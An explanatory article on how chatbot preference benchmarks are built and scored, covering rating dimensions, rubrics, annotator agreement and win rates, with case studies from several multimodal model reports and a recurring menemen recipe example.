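# Human preference benchmarks for chatbot responses: rating dimensions and the reliability of annotators

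## What a preference benchmark measures

A preference benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for testing chatbots, with responses scored on how good people find them and not only on whether they match an answer key. Developers use such benchmarks for requests that have many acceptable answers, such as explaining a chart or describing a video. The sets often contain only a few hundred to about a thousand prompts. Companies build many of them for their own use and usually do not publish them. Some test multimodal chatbots, which take images, video or audio as well as text.

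For example, a user uploads a photo of a pan of eggs and asks, "What is this and how do I make it?" The dish is menemen, a Turkish breakfast of eggs scrambled into soft tomatoes and green peppers. One chatbot replies in three sentences. It names the dish, says to soften the peppers in oil and cook chopped tomatoes with them, and says to stir in the eggs and stop while they are still loose. Another chatbot writes four hundred words without a mistake in the prose, neatly divided under headings, with some history, ingredients, timings and serving tips. But it misidentifies the dish as shakshuka, in which whole eggs are poached in a spiced tomato sauce, and gives a recipe that would work for shakshuka.

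### Why an answer key is not enough

An exam-style benchmark would pair the photo with a multiple-choice question. *Ming-Omni* (Gong, Zou et al., 2025), a report on a multimodal chatbot from the Chinese company Ant, describes a test with 6,530 such questions about dishes. Annotators checked the right answer to each question and wrote four wrong ones that a weak model might choose. The answers are easy to mark, and the team's own model, Ming-Lite-Omni, scored 44.3%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the test cannot show whether the model can explain how to cook the dish. The team built a separate preference benchmark of 1,025 samples to measure the quality of whole responses.

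*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally states the difficulty of grading a response. Let A(Q) be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. Grading a response R means deciding whether R belongs to A(Q). If A(Q) has one member, a computer can compare the two strings. Most questions have too many correct answers to list, because people can word the same point in countless ways. Multiple choice avoids this problem by listing one correct answer among several wrong ones, but the model then has to pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing one.

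Answer options can make a question much easier. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, it reached 51% without seeing the image or the question. The team grants that a chatbot taking the test normally may not use such shortcuts, but a good score is still weak evidence that it could have answered without the options. *WorldCuisines* (2024), a benchmark of dishes from around the world, found a similar gap with food photos. Models of that time scored between 30% and 80% with options, and below 20% when they had to name the dish themselves. Those models are long out of date, but the two formats still test different skills.

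There is a better way to grade the half of the menemen request that asks for the dish's name. Chandak and colleagues let the chatbot answer freely, then give a second model the reference answer and ask only whether the two match. Recent models do this about as reliably as people do. If the reference answer were "menemen", the second model would reject "shakshuka". But the method needs a question specific enough to have one answer, and "how do I make it?" has several, since Turkish cooks disagree even on whether menemen takes onion.

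Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls them ineffective for open-ended questions. For example, the shakshuka recipe mentions eggs, tomatoes, peppers and oil, so it could easily share more words with a detailed reference recipe for menemen than the three correct sentences do. A person or a model therefore has to read the response and judge it.

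### The parts of a benchmark

Every preference benchmark has prompts, responses, judges, a rubric and a rule for combining the judgments. Every model under test responds to the same prompts. Careful teams hide from the judges which model wrote each response. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), for instance, annotators saw anonymous responses in random order and could not see one another's scores.

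The judges may be annotators, whom the developer recruits for the task, or a model judge, a language model that takes their place. An example from Zheng and colleagues shows that a model judge can pick the better reply and still miss an error in it. The team put a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds to LLaMA-13B, a base model without further tuning, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations. Both correctly answered that the money supply grows. The team then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's output was repetitive and barely an answer, while Vicuna's had three tidy paragraphs. GPT-4, as judge, favoured Vicuna's reply, which was clearly the better one, and described it as "relevant and accurate". But the first of the three paragraphs has bond purchases pushing mortgage rates up, when they ordinarily push them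 down.

A rubric is the written set of definitions and score descriptions that judges follow. Some rubrics are much more specific than others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, gives model judges a fluency rubric that describes three levels, from 1 (many errors that make the answer hard to understand) to 3 (few or no errors). Its relevance rubric uses a scale from 1 to 5 but does not describe the levels, so each judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Both egg recipes earn full marks under the fluency rubric, as they should, because fluency does not depend on which dish a recipe is for.

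Aggregation turns many judgements into one figure, most simply by averaging. Suppose an annotator scores the two responses on the five dimensions *Ming-Omni* uses, and does notice that the long one gets the dish wrong. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | Short, right (menemen) | Long, wrong (shakshuka) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Richness (useful information and detail) | 2 | 5 |
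| Appropriateness of format | 4 | 5 |
| Correctness | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The wrong response wins even though the annotator caught the error. An annotator who missed it would presumably give 5 for correctness as well, and the shakshuka recipe would get a perfect score. In real results, too, different models can lead on different dimensions. On the preference benchmark in *Ming-Omni*, the competing model Qwen2.5-VL-7B led on richness (3.828 against 3.498), and Ming-Lite-Omni led on correctness (3.856 against 3.741). The averages alone, 4.274 and 4.296, show almost nothing about how the models differ.

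### Reviewing the questions and scoring the responses

Reports on benchmarks often mention "human annotators" without specifying whether they reviewed the test items or scored the chatbot's responses. Reviewers check that the photo is sharp enough, that the question makes sense, and that the reference answer, if there is one, is correct. Scorers read the responses and judge them. Good work on one job does not guarantee good work on the other. For example, a reviewer may correctly confirm that a photo shows menemen, a Turkish egg dish, but a scorer who has never eaten a Turkish breakfast may still give a high score to a response that mistakes it for shakshuka and provides a shakshuka recipe.

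*Ming-Omni* states that skilled annotators reviewed all the test samples to make the benchmark clean and reliable. This claim is about the questions, and is not evidence that anyone scored the responses carefully or that two scorers would have given the same marks. In *M2-omni* (2025), a report on another multimodal chatbot, GPT-4o drafted reference answers for nearly 300 samples from real users' conversations, and people corrected the drafts. GPT-4o then scored the responses against the corrected answers, and annotators checked selected cases. For the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, the team checked the test items one by one, and three annotators independently scored each response.

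*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a test of open-ended writing in Khmer, reports two separate studies. In one, a native speaker from the research team rated 240 responses without seeing the model names or reference answers. In the other, the team audited samples of the reference answers. The rubric lets the rater answer "unsure" on correctness, and the analysis treats such answers as missing. With this option, an annotator who does not recognise menemen would not have to guess. But the average for correctness covers only the responses that the rater felt able to judge, which may well be the easier ones. The study also had only one rater, so the ratings cannot be checked against another person's.

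### Ratings, comparisons and win rates

Judges can evaluate responses in two basic ways. In a pointwise rating, they score one response by itself, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, they choose between two responses to the same prompt, and some benchmarks allow a tie. The creative-writing study used both. Three annotators rated 100 responses on several dimensions of writing quality, which gave up to 300 ratings per dimension. For a separate set of 30 pairs, one annotator per pair marked a preference on a five-level scale.

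Annotators use rating scales differently, so one annotator's 3 can be another's 4. A five-point scale can also hide a small but real difference. Pairwise comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 378 with 28 models. Comparisons can also magnify differences that should not count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that judges had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases with pointwise scores. The judges were language models, so these figures do not carry over directly to people.

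A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts, and A wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 60%, while leaving the ties out gives 50 of 80, or 62.5%. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) counts a tie as half a point, and Zheng and colleagues report win rates without ties. A win rate also depends on the opponents, because 45% against strong models may be a better result than 60% against weak ones.

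The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each chatbot one number for its strength, here a for model A and b for model B, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If model A's strength a is 1.0 and model B's strength b is 0.5, then exp(a) is about 2.72 and exp(b) about 1.65, and A should win 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or 62%, of the comparisons. Only the difference between the strengths matters, so 11.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. In practice, analysts start from the recorded wins and losses and look for the strengths that make those results most probable. They can then rank models that were never compared directly, if a chain of common opponents links them.

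The formula assumes that one number per model is enough. If model A is better at recipes and model B at poems, their strengths depend on how many recipe prompts the prompt set contains. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce the pattern. The formula also does not allow for ties, and Petrova and colleagues use an extended version that does.

A published win rate can be calculated from ratings of individual responses, without anyone comparing two responses side by side. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate each response from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings into comparisons in which the higher rating wins and equal ratings tie. A 5 against a 4 therefore counts as much as a 5 against a 1. The averages in the table above would become a win for shakshuka if they were converted this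 way.

### Where the practice came from

Petrova and colleagues trace the idea of turning comparisons into a scale to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927, and the Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. Rating dimensions for chatbots came from earlier research, in which people had long scored the output of summarisers and conversational systems. In a typical study, *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* (2020), six judges with degrees in computer science scored 200 news summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency with the facts, and fluency. Such criteria suited one task at a time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out that they were hard to apply to language models, which do many tasks, and that a single overall score became standard. Public sites where visitors vote between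 two anonymous chatbots also collect a single overall judgement.

Meanwhile, preferences had become training data. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its responses score well with the reward model. Lambert thinks this mostly changes the chatbot's style, including its tone and format. Multimodal chatbots adopted preference training later, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most still skipped it.

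This history affects how the scores should be interpreted, because training and testing can rely on the same kind of judgement. If annotators tend to prefer long, confident recipes, a model trained on their choices will write more recipes like that. A benchmark with similar annotators will then score the change as an improvement.

How far to trust a preference score therefore depends on whether annotators agree more than chance would produce, what influences their judgements besides the quality named in the rubric, and whether high scores go to correct responses. There is reason to doubt the last. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators rate overall quality and another mark specific errors in the same responses. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A good answer to one of these questions also wouldn't settle the others. For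 example, ten annotators might agree completely and ignore length and tone, but all prefer the shakshuka recipe because none of them had ever seen menemen.

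## Case reports: how developers build and review their own benchmarks

Developers describe their in-house benchmarks in the technical reports they publish alongside new models. Five such reports on multimodal chatbots give enough detail to compare how the teams worked. The oldest is Meta's *Chameleon* (2024), about a model that replies in both text and pictures. The other four are from 2025: Ant's *M2-omni* and *Ming-Omni*, Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*, and *Ming-Flash-Omni*, about Ming-Omni's successor. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in these reports, but anyone who builds a preference benchmark still has to decide where to get prompts, who checks them and who scores the responses.

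### Where the prompts come from

*M2-omni* draws on real users' conversations, including questions about charts, maths problems and text in photos. These prompts probably include the badly lit photos and vague follow-up questions of everyday use. But the team doesn't explain how it chose its samples from all the conversations, so they could be typical, unusually hard or easy to grade.

The prompts in *Ming-Omni* are further from real use. The team built the benchmark with the same pipeline it used for its preference training data, starting with users' conversations in apps, search queries from websites and existing instruction datasets. Many of these were text only, so the team used search engines to find matching images. Multimodal models then wrote questions and answers about the images, and models and annotators assessed the quality of each pair.

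Suppose a user typed "how do I make menemen?" without a photo. The pipeline could find a picture of menemen on the web, and a model could write the question "What is this dish, and how is it cooked?" The result looks like the request from the user with the pan of eggs, but no user sent it. A picture that ranks high in a search for menemen is likely to be sharp, well lit and typical of the dish, so it may be easier for the chatbot than a user's phone photo.

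Meta hired people through an outside vendor to write prompts they would give a chatbot that can produce images. Three annotators then checked whether each prompt was clear, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. This left 1,048 prompts, 441 of them with images. Meta acknowledged that people paid to imagine requests differ from real users.

Kuaishou drew 150 questions about videos and 150 about images from a larger internal benchmark. All are open-ended, and the team wanted them to reflect Chinese-language use and the short videos on its platform. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* describes the range of images and videos in some detail but does not identify who wrote the questions.

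For *Ming-Flash-Omni*, Ant's team built a test of conversations about streaming video. Staff picked 380 videos by hand, including documentaries, TV shows and video games. A closed commercial model then annotated them, and ten people revised the dialogue, producing 2,200 question-answer pairs, or about six per video. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because a model that misunderstands one video may get all six questions about it wrong.

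### Correcting a draft

GPT-4o drafted the reference answers for *M2-omni*, with the rating criteria as its instructions, and annotators revised the drafts rather than writing their own answers. If GPT-4o had called the menemen shakshuka, a good annotator would have corrected the name and the recipe but would have had little reason to change the headings, the length or the order of the steps. The finished reference can therefore be correct and still resemble GPT-4o's writing.

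GPT-4o used these references to score the responses, including its own. It came first with an average of 4.64, just ahead of the two preference-trained versions of M2-omni at 4.598. GPT-4o was a strong model at the time and may have deserved the win. It also did not rate its own answers highest on every dimension. On informativeness, M2-omni's name for richness, it gave itself 3.854 and the open model InternVL2-26B 4.15. But a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.04 lead came from better responses and how much from references that already sounded like GPT-4o.

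The later *Ming-Flash-Omni* test follows nearly the same procedure. A closed model writes the first version, ten annotators revise it, and a closed model such as GPT-4o scores the responses against the revised answers. The annotators were instructed to make the dialogue fit "human conversational preferences", so the reference answers reflect their taste as well as their knowledge.

The *Ming-Omni* team had a second group of annotators check the first group's work on its multiple-choice questions. The team doesn't mention a similar check for the preference benchmark, and it doesn't report how many samples its reviewers rejected or changed.

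*SocialOmni* (2026), a research benchmark of how multimodal models take part in conversations, gives a fuller account of its item review. Eight trained annotators worked on the benchmark, and every retained item went through three independent checks, a cross-review and a decision by a senior annotator. Before that decision, the annotators agreed on 94.2% of the labels for perception tasks and 91.8% for interaction tasks. These raw percentages include some agreement by chance, and they measure agreement about the test items, not about chatbots' responses.

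### Who scores, and what happens when they disagree

GPT-4o scored the *M2-omni* responses on a satisfaction scale from 1 ("totally unsatisfied, totally unacceptable") to 5 ("completely satisfied, almost perfect"). The same five descriptions apply to relevance, fluency, informativeness and format. For each dimension, a 3 means a few obvious problems, and the judge has to decide what counts as an obvious problem with, for example, informativeness.

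The team does not say how many "selected cases" annotators checked, how it selected them or how often people agreed with GPT-4o. The same report contains a smaller test of 50 conversations in which the chatbot could reply with pictures as well as text. In that test, GPT-4o scored whole conversations from 0 to 5 and left out the format dimension, so the report's two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

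Kuaishou used only human annotators. Four chatbots each answered 300 questions, and three annotators evaluated each of the 1,200 responses, for a total of 3,600 evaluations. The team then combined the three scores for each response. A professional panel from outside the company resolved disagreements between annotators.

The panel could be very useful for a photo like the one of menemen. Suppose two annotators have never seen the dish and give the shakshuka recipe a 5 for correctness, while a third recognises it and gives the recipe a 2. The average is 4 and the majority score is 5, but a panel with time to look the dish up could side with the third annotator, who was right. However, the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* does not define a disagreement. It could mean any difference, such as a 4 against a 5, or only a gap of two points or more. The team also doesn't report how many responses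 went to the panel, so readers can't tell how much it affected the published scores. And the panel can't correct a mistake that all three annotators make, because it only reviews responses on which they disagree.

Another way to deal with disagreement is to discard the item. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, three doctoral students in computer science labelled every sample independently. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria written for them were invalid, then 15% because the three preferences conflicted. It kept 3,725, which implies a starting set of about 5,700 to 6,000. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the set has lost the close calls, so a reward model will probably look more reliable on it than in use.

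When Meta compared Chameleon with rival models, it kept the cases where annotators disagreed and counted them. Three annotators judged each pair of responses and could call them about equal. All three gave the same verdict on roughly 28% to 35% of pairs, depending on the rival model. Each gave a different verdict on a little over 10% of pairs, which Meta recorded as ties. Random choices among the three verdicts would have produced full agreement on 11% of pairs and three different verdicts on 22%. The annotators agreed more often than that, but on most pairs one of them still dissented from the other two. Meta's team suggested that Chameleon and its rivals were often close in quality.

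*Ming-Omni* does not identify who or what scored the responses, in either the main text or the appendix. A model judge is at least as plausible as the human raters that the name "human preference benchmark" suggests. GPT-4o judged M2-omni, an earlier model from the same company and many of the same authors, and the video test for Ming-Omni's successor uses a similar judge. The Ming-Omni team nonetheless concludes that its model shows "better human-centric interaction patterns when communicating with real users", though the report does not describe real users talking to the model or rating it.

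### What developers report

The table compares the five cases. For *Ming-Flash-Omni*, it covers the video conversation test because the newer report's in-house tests do not include the preference benchmark from Ming-Omni.

| | *Chameleon* | *M2-omni* | *Ming-Omni* | *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* | *Ming-Flash-Omni* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,048 prompts | Nearly 300 samples | 1,025 samples | 150 video and 150 image questions | 2,200 question-answer pairs on 380 videos |
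| Source of prompts | People hired to imagine requests | Real users' dialogues | User conversations, search queries and instruction datasets, with web images | Real images and videos; question writers not stated | Hand-picked videos; first version of the dialogue by a closed model |
| Who reviewed the items | Three annotators per prompt | Annotators, who corrected GPT-4o's reference answers | Skilled annotators, number not stated | People, item by item | Ten annotators |
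| Who scored the responses | People | GPT-4o | Not stated | People | A closed model such as GPT-4o |
| Annotators per response | Three | Not stated, and only on selected cases | Not stated | Three, plus a panel for disagreements | None |
| Agreement reported | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Data released | Prompts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No | Promised |

The oldest report gives the most detail about its annotators. Five cases are too few to show a trend, but reports from 2025 clearly did not have to disclose as much as Meta had a year earlier. Kuaishou did not report how well its annotators agreed, though its team could easily have calculated this from the three independent scores it already had for every response.

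*PlaylistEval* (2026) tests model judges on very long videos, using pairs of answers in which one is meant to be better. To check that people also saw the difference, its team had three annotators compare the answers in each of 152 pairs, with the intended winner in a random position. One item in ten was a trivial question to test attention, and the team discarded all ratings from anyone who failed it. Agreement between annotators was 0.781, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators picked the intended answer in 93% of individual ratings, and the majority voted against it in five of the 152 pairs.

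The work took 87 hours at an average of $8.23 an hour, or about $716 in wages, which is a small sum for a company that trains chatbots. The high agreement would not necessarily carry over to an ordinary preference benchmark, because the interface underlined the differences between the two answers and each pair had a winner by design. Annotators who choose between two decent recipes, for example, have no underlined differences and no intended winner.

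### The common ancestor

Both Ant teams credit SuperCLUE-V, a Chinese benchmark for multimodal chatbots, as the inspiration for their rating dimensions. *M2-omni* uses four: relevance, fluency, informativeness and format. *Ming-Omni* uses the same four under slightly different names and adds correctness. Neither team explains which dimensions it copied, changed or invented, so neither list should be treated as SuperCLUE-V's own, and SuperCLUE-V's makers may not have tested the definitions that Ant used. Kuaishou's list also includes relevance, fluency and correctness, but its team does not mention SuperCLUE-V where it introduces them.

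The SuperCLUE group has kept publishing multimodal rankings. SenseTime (2026), a Chinese AI company that did well in the December 2025 edition, lists the rankings' three main dimensions as basic cognition, visual reasoning and visual application. These are types of task, whereas relevance and fluency are qualities of a response, so a chatbot could score well on visual reasoning with dull, badly formatted answers. Benchmarks in the same family can therefore use "dimension" to mean quite different things.

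Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. An average of 4.6 in *M2-omni* and 4.3 in *Ming-Omni* come from different prompts and dimensions, and possibly from different kinds of judge. In *Ming-Flash-Omni*, the team changed the dimensions again, to accuracy, completeness, relevance, naturalness and proactivity, and converted the five-point scores linearly to a 100-point scale. The paper does not give the formula. A score of 4 becomes 75 if 1 maps to 0 and 5 maps to 100, but 80 if the team multiplied by 20.

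### What a private benchmark protects

The main argument for secrecy is that a published test can end up in the web text developers use to train chatbots, a problem called leakage or contamination. A chatbot trained on the menemen question and its reference recipe can repeat the recipe without recognising anything in the photo, so its score rises even though it is no better at identifying food.

Kuaishou gives leakage between public benchmarks and training data as its first reason for building an internal benchmark. Its team compared its training data with public benchmarks, removed close matches, and found serious leakage in several public datasets. For the internal set, it uses timestamps to exclude material that might have been in the training data, and it regularly adds new items. It also downloaded the three rival models and ran them on its own computers, so the questions never had to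 leave the company.

A team that uses GPT-4o as its judge cannot take that last precaution. The *M2-omni* team had to send its prompts, reference answers and responses to a model run by OpenAI. The test was therefore private only in the sense that nobody had published it, though OpenAI did not necessarily train on this material.

Kuaishou's team also found public benchmarks too focused on English, too reliant on multiple-choice questions and too far removed from its short-video business. An English exam, for example, is a poor test of whether Chinese users will like a chatbot's description of a cooking clip. Privacy can also be a reason to keep a benchmark closed, especially when the prompts come from real users, who may not have agreed to have their photos published.

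A benchmark can fit a developer's own products and still be public. Kuaishou published a second benchmark, KC-MMBench, with 1,840 items from its short-video and shopping services. One task is to decide whether two photos show the same product. These tasks have fixed answers, so outsiders can run the test and check the score. Kuaishou kept the open-ended questions private, although those are the ones for which outsiders would most need to see the annotators' judgements.

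Keeping test questions secret also does not prevent a subtler kind of leakage, in which the training data contain no test questions but come from the same source. The *Ming-Omni* team used one pipeline to build both its preference training data and its preference benchmark, and describes no step to remove overlaps between them. Even if the two share no items, the team's model was trained on the same kinds of question, about images found in the same way. The model it was compared with, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had no training data from this pipeline. The *M2-omni* team likewise used real users' prompts for both training and testing, and its annotators chose the better training responses by the same four dimensions that GPT-4o later scored.

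*Ming-Flash-Omni* reports a lead on an in-house benchmark that is hard to interpret. On Ant's own test of knowledge about landmarks, famous people and dishes, its model scored 64.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7. On MMMU, a public test of college-level knowledge, Gemini led by 80.9 to 77.1. Ant had trained its model on a large collection of encyclopedic data that included the subjects of its in-house test. The model may know more about those subjects, which would help users who ask about them. It may also have learned the style of question that Ant's staff tend to write. Only a test of the same subjects written by someone outside Ant could separate the two explanations.

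Kuaishou's process has a similar loop. Its team used benchmark results and feedback from human evaluations to find tasks on which the model did badly, then built preference data for those tasks. The team also adds test items that target the model's weaknesses. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but each round of training brings the model closer to what scores well in this team's evaluations, and rival models don't get that training.

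### When the developer ranks its own model

The developer's own model often wins narrowly on an in-house benchmark. Ming-Omni's model beat its only listed rival by 0.022 points out of 5. Keye-VL led on the video questions by 3.33 to 3.31, and each score was based on only 150 questions. Margins this small can depend on which rivals the developer includes, which settings it runs them with, which questions it keeps and how it weights the scores, even when each decision looks harmless on its own.

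*Chameleon* reports win rates against two versions of GPT-4V's replies. At the time, GPT-4V's API returned only text, while Chameleon could include pictures. Against the text-only replies, Chameleon had a win rate of 61.7%. Meta then had GPT-4V write captions for pictures to add to its replies, and used an image generator to produce the pictures. Against these illustrated replies, Chameleon's win rate fell to 51.6%. Both comparisons are defensible, but a reader who saw only the first would think much more highly of Chameleon. Outsiders could not have worked out the second result without the prompts and responses.

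In Kuaishou's test, Keye-VL and MiMo-VL reasoned before they answered, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 answered directly. Reasoning may have helped Keye-VL, but it cannot explain all the results, since MiMo-VL still finished well behind Qwen2.5-VL on video. The team does not mention hiding the models' names from the annotators. If the annotators knew which response came from their client's model, some may have rated it more generously.

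Developers can also be biased in how they interpret their results. On the image questions, Keye-VL tied for last place on creativity. In the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*, the team describes this result "not as a deficiency but as a reflection of a deliberate design focus". It offers no such excuse for its rivals' weak scores. To its credit, the team also lists its model's faults at some length, including errors in reading Chinese text and in following the order of events. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone made up results, but readers cannot tell an honest team from a careless one because both would publish much the same report.

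Publishing the test is one remedy. Zhipu AI, which develops chatbots itself, worked with university researchers on *AlignMMBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of how well multimodal models serve as helpful assistants in Chinese. Anyone can rerun it and dispute the result, but publication also exposes it to the leakage that Kuaishou wanted to avoid.

Another remedy is to have outsiders rank the models. *Seeing and Understanding*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, evaluated multimodal models in Chinese, relying mainly on human judgement. The group's later annual report, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 models. It used original questions designed to prevent cheating, and experts assessed perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety. Academics who have no chatbot of their own have less reason to favour one, and they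 can keep their questions from every developer. But they lack a company's records of what its users ask, so their test may fit any particular product less well.

Developers still choose which outside results to advertise, and they have little reason to publicize a ranking well below first. SenseTime announced its SuperCLUE score of 75.35 under a headline that called its model "No.1 in China".

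## Rating dimensions: definitions, overlap and combination

Ming-Lite-Omni's narrow lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on what the five dimensions mean and how much each one counts. *Ming-Omni* gives only the names of its dimensions. *M2-omni* and the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* define theirs, and the definitions differ more than the names do.

### Five qualities of a recipe

Both reports define a relevant response as one that fits the user's request and the accompanying image or video. They agree less on fluency. The *M2-omni* team wants a response to be natural, smooth, clear and human-like, while Kuaishou's team looks for correct grammar, coherence, logical flow and readability.

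Richness, which the M2-omni team calls informativeness, covers relevant information, knowledge and reasoning, as well as depth and "innovation". Kuaishou's team calls it comprehensiveness and defines it by task. A description should cover the main subjects and the finer details, and an answer to a question should include an explanation as well as the result. Only the M2-omni team defines format appropriateness, as a clear structure that suits the type of prompt. Only Kuaishou's team defines correctness, as whether the response is accurate about the image or video and whether any outside knowledge in it is true. Kuaishou's team also scores creativity, mainly for creative tasks.

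The invented examples below show what a 2 and a 4 might look like for the photo of menemen.

| Dimension | A response that earns a 2 | A response that earns a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Advice on choosing a frying pan, with one line about eggs | The dish and its recipe, then a paragraph on Turkish coffee |
| Fluency | Broken sentences that leave the cook guessing when the eggs go in | Easy to read, apart from one clumsy sentence |
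| Richness | Three sentences without quantities or timings | Quantities and timings, but no advice for watery tomatoes |
| Format appropriateness | The whole recipe squeezed into one table cell | Numbered steps, but with the ingredients listed after them |
| Correctness | A recipe for shakshuka | The right dish and a recipe that works, but the green peppers in the photo are described as red |

Even with these definitions, it is unclear how many scores one mistake should lower. In the invented scores for the two egg recipes, the shakshuka recipe averaged 4.4, partly because it got a 5 for relevance. Kuaishou's definition also requires a relevant response to stay connected to the picture, so a strict annotator might give the recipe a 3 instead. Its average would then be 4.0, below the menemen recipe's 4.2.

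Richness has the same problem. If it counts only information that helps the user, a long shakshuka recipe isn't very rich for someone who wants to make menemen, so the wrong name lowers a third score. If it counts any information on the subject, a chatbot can raise its score by making things up. A rubric can use either definition, but it has to tell annotators which one.

### One name, many meanings

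This confusion predates chatbot benchmarks. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. The team grouped the evaluations by what the researchers had apparently measured and found 71 distinct qualities.

"Fluency" had 15 meanings or combinations of meanings, including grammar, readability and how human the text seemed. "Informativeness" had four, one of which was whether the content was correct given the input. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, the researchers gave no definition.

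These counts are rough, and another team might have found more or fewer meanings of fluency. The reviewers often had to guess what a paper had measured, and they tested their consistency on sets of ten other papers. Even among the five reviewers who agreed most, agreement on the quality measured was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The low agreement also supports the team's complaint, since specialists who read the papers closely often could not tell what the scores meant.

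*A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024), which covers systems that turn data into text, again found that researchers used the same names for different things. In *UFEval* (2025), Hong, Ying and colleagues collected 112 qualities for judging text and images, and had to add symbols to distinguish those that had the same name but different definitions.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists four common criteria in language research: fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality. In this list, fluency means the quality of a single sentence, and coherence means the overall flow. A recipe with perfect sentences in the wrong order would get full marks for fluency under this definition but lose marks under Kuaishou's. Relevance means the importance of the content, which makes sense for a summary but is not the same as answering the user's question.

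Howcroft and colleagues recommend that researchers publish at least the name and definition of each quality and the exact question annotators were asked. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a reporting form that draws partly on their work. A developer who keeps a benchmark's test questions private can still follow this advice.

### Writing a usable rubric

Besides a definition, annotators need anchored score levels, which describe what a response at each level looks like. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) has a good set for grammar. A 4 allows a few minor errors, a 3 has obvious errors that affect how a sentence comes across, and a 2 has severe errors that can hide what the writer meant. These levels are easier to apply than the M2-omni team's wording, "a few obvious problems".

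For a paper on measuring the quality of conversation, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, had six dialogue researchers rate 660 replies. Each reply got six scores:

- whether it was understandable (0 or 1)
- whether it sounded natural (1 to 3)
- whether it continued the conversation (1 to 3)
- whether it was interesting (1 to 3)
- whether it used a fact supplied with the conversation (0 or 1)
- its overall quality (1 to 5).

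The scales are short, and the instructions include sample replies for most levels, such as "thats true . i agree ." for a 1 on interest. The researchers first tried the rubric on five conversations, measured their agreement, and met to discuss it. They then changed the score for continuing the conversation from two levels to three. A trial like this takes little work, and it can reveal that raters interpret a definition differently before they have scored hundreds of responses.

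The rubric has no score for truth, however. One sample reply that gets the top score of 3 for interest falsely calls *Space Jam* the highest-grossing film of all time. Leaving out truth was reasonable for research on casual conversation, but a chatbot developer who copied the rubric would reward interesting replies even when they were false.

Each question should also cover only one quality. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined two or more, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. An annotator who finds a text grammatical but hard to read can't answer that question well. The definitions of fluency and informativeness in the two chatbot reports carry the same risk, because one annotator may think mainly of depth and another of originality.

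Correctness works better as two ratings, one for whether the response describes the photo correctly and one for whether its other claims are true. The shakshuka recipe fails the first but could pass the second, since everything in it may be true of shakshuka. A response that recognises menemen but calls it a Mexican dish passes only the first. A single score doesn't distinguish these mistakes, although the developer would probably fix the first with better training on images and the second with better factual knowledge.

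An "unsure" option, like the one in *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, would help with both questions. Someone who has never seen menemen may still know whether the cooking advice is sound. The developer can send the unsure cases to someone who knows Turkish food instead of leaving them out of the average.

### Testing whether the scores overlap

Even with a clear rubric, annotators can show a halo effect, in which a general impression or a single quality raises or lowers their scores on other dimensions. Someone who likes the neat headings in the shakshuka recipe may trust the rest of it and give it a 5 for correctness without checking the dish. Mehri and Eskenazi told their annotators not to let one score affect the others. Developers can go further and have different people score different dimensions, or have each person rate one dimension for every response before starting the next.

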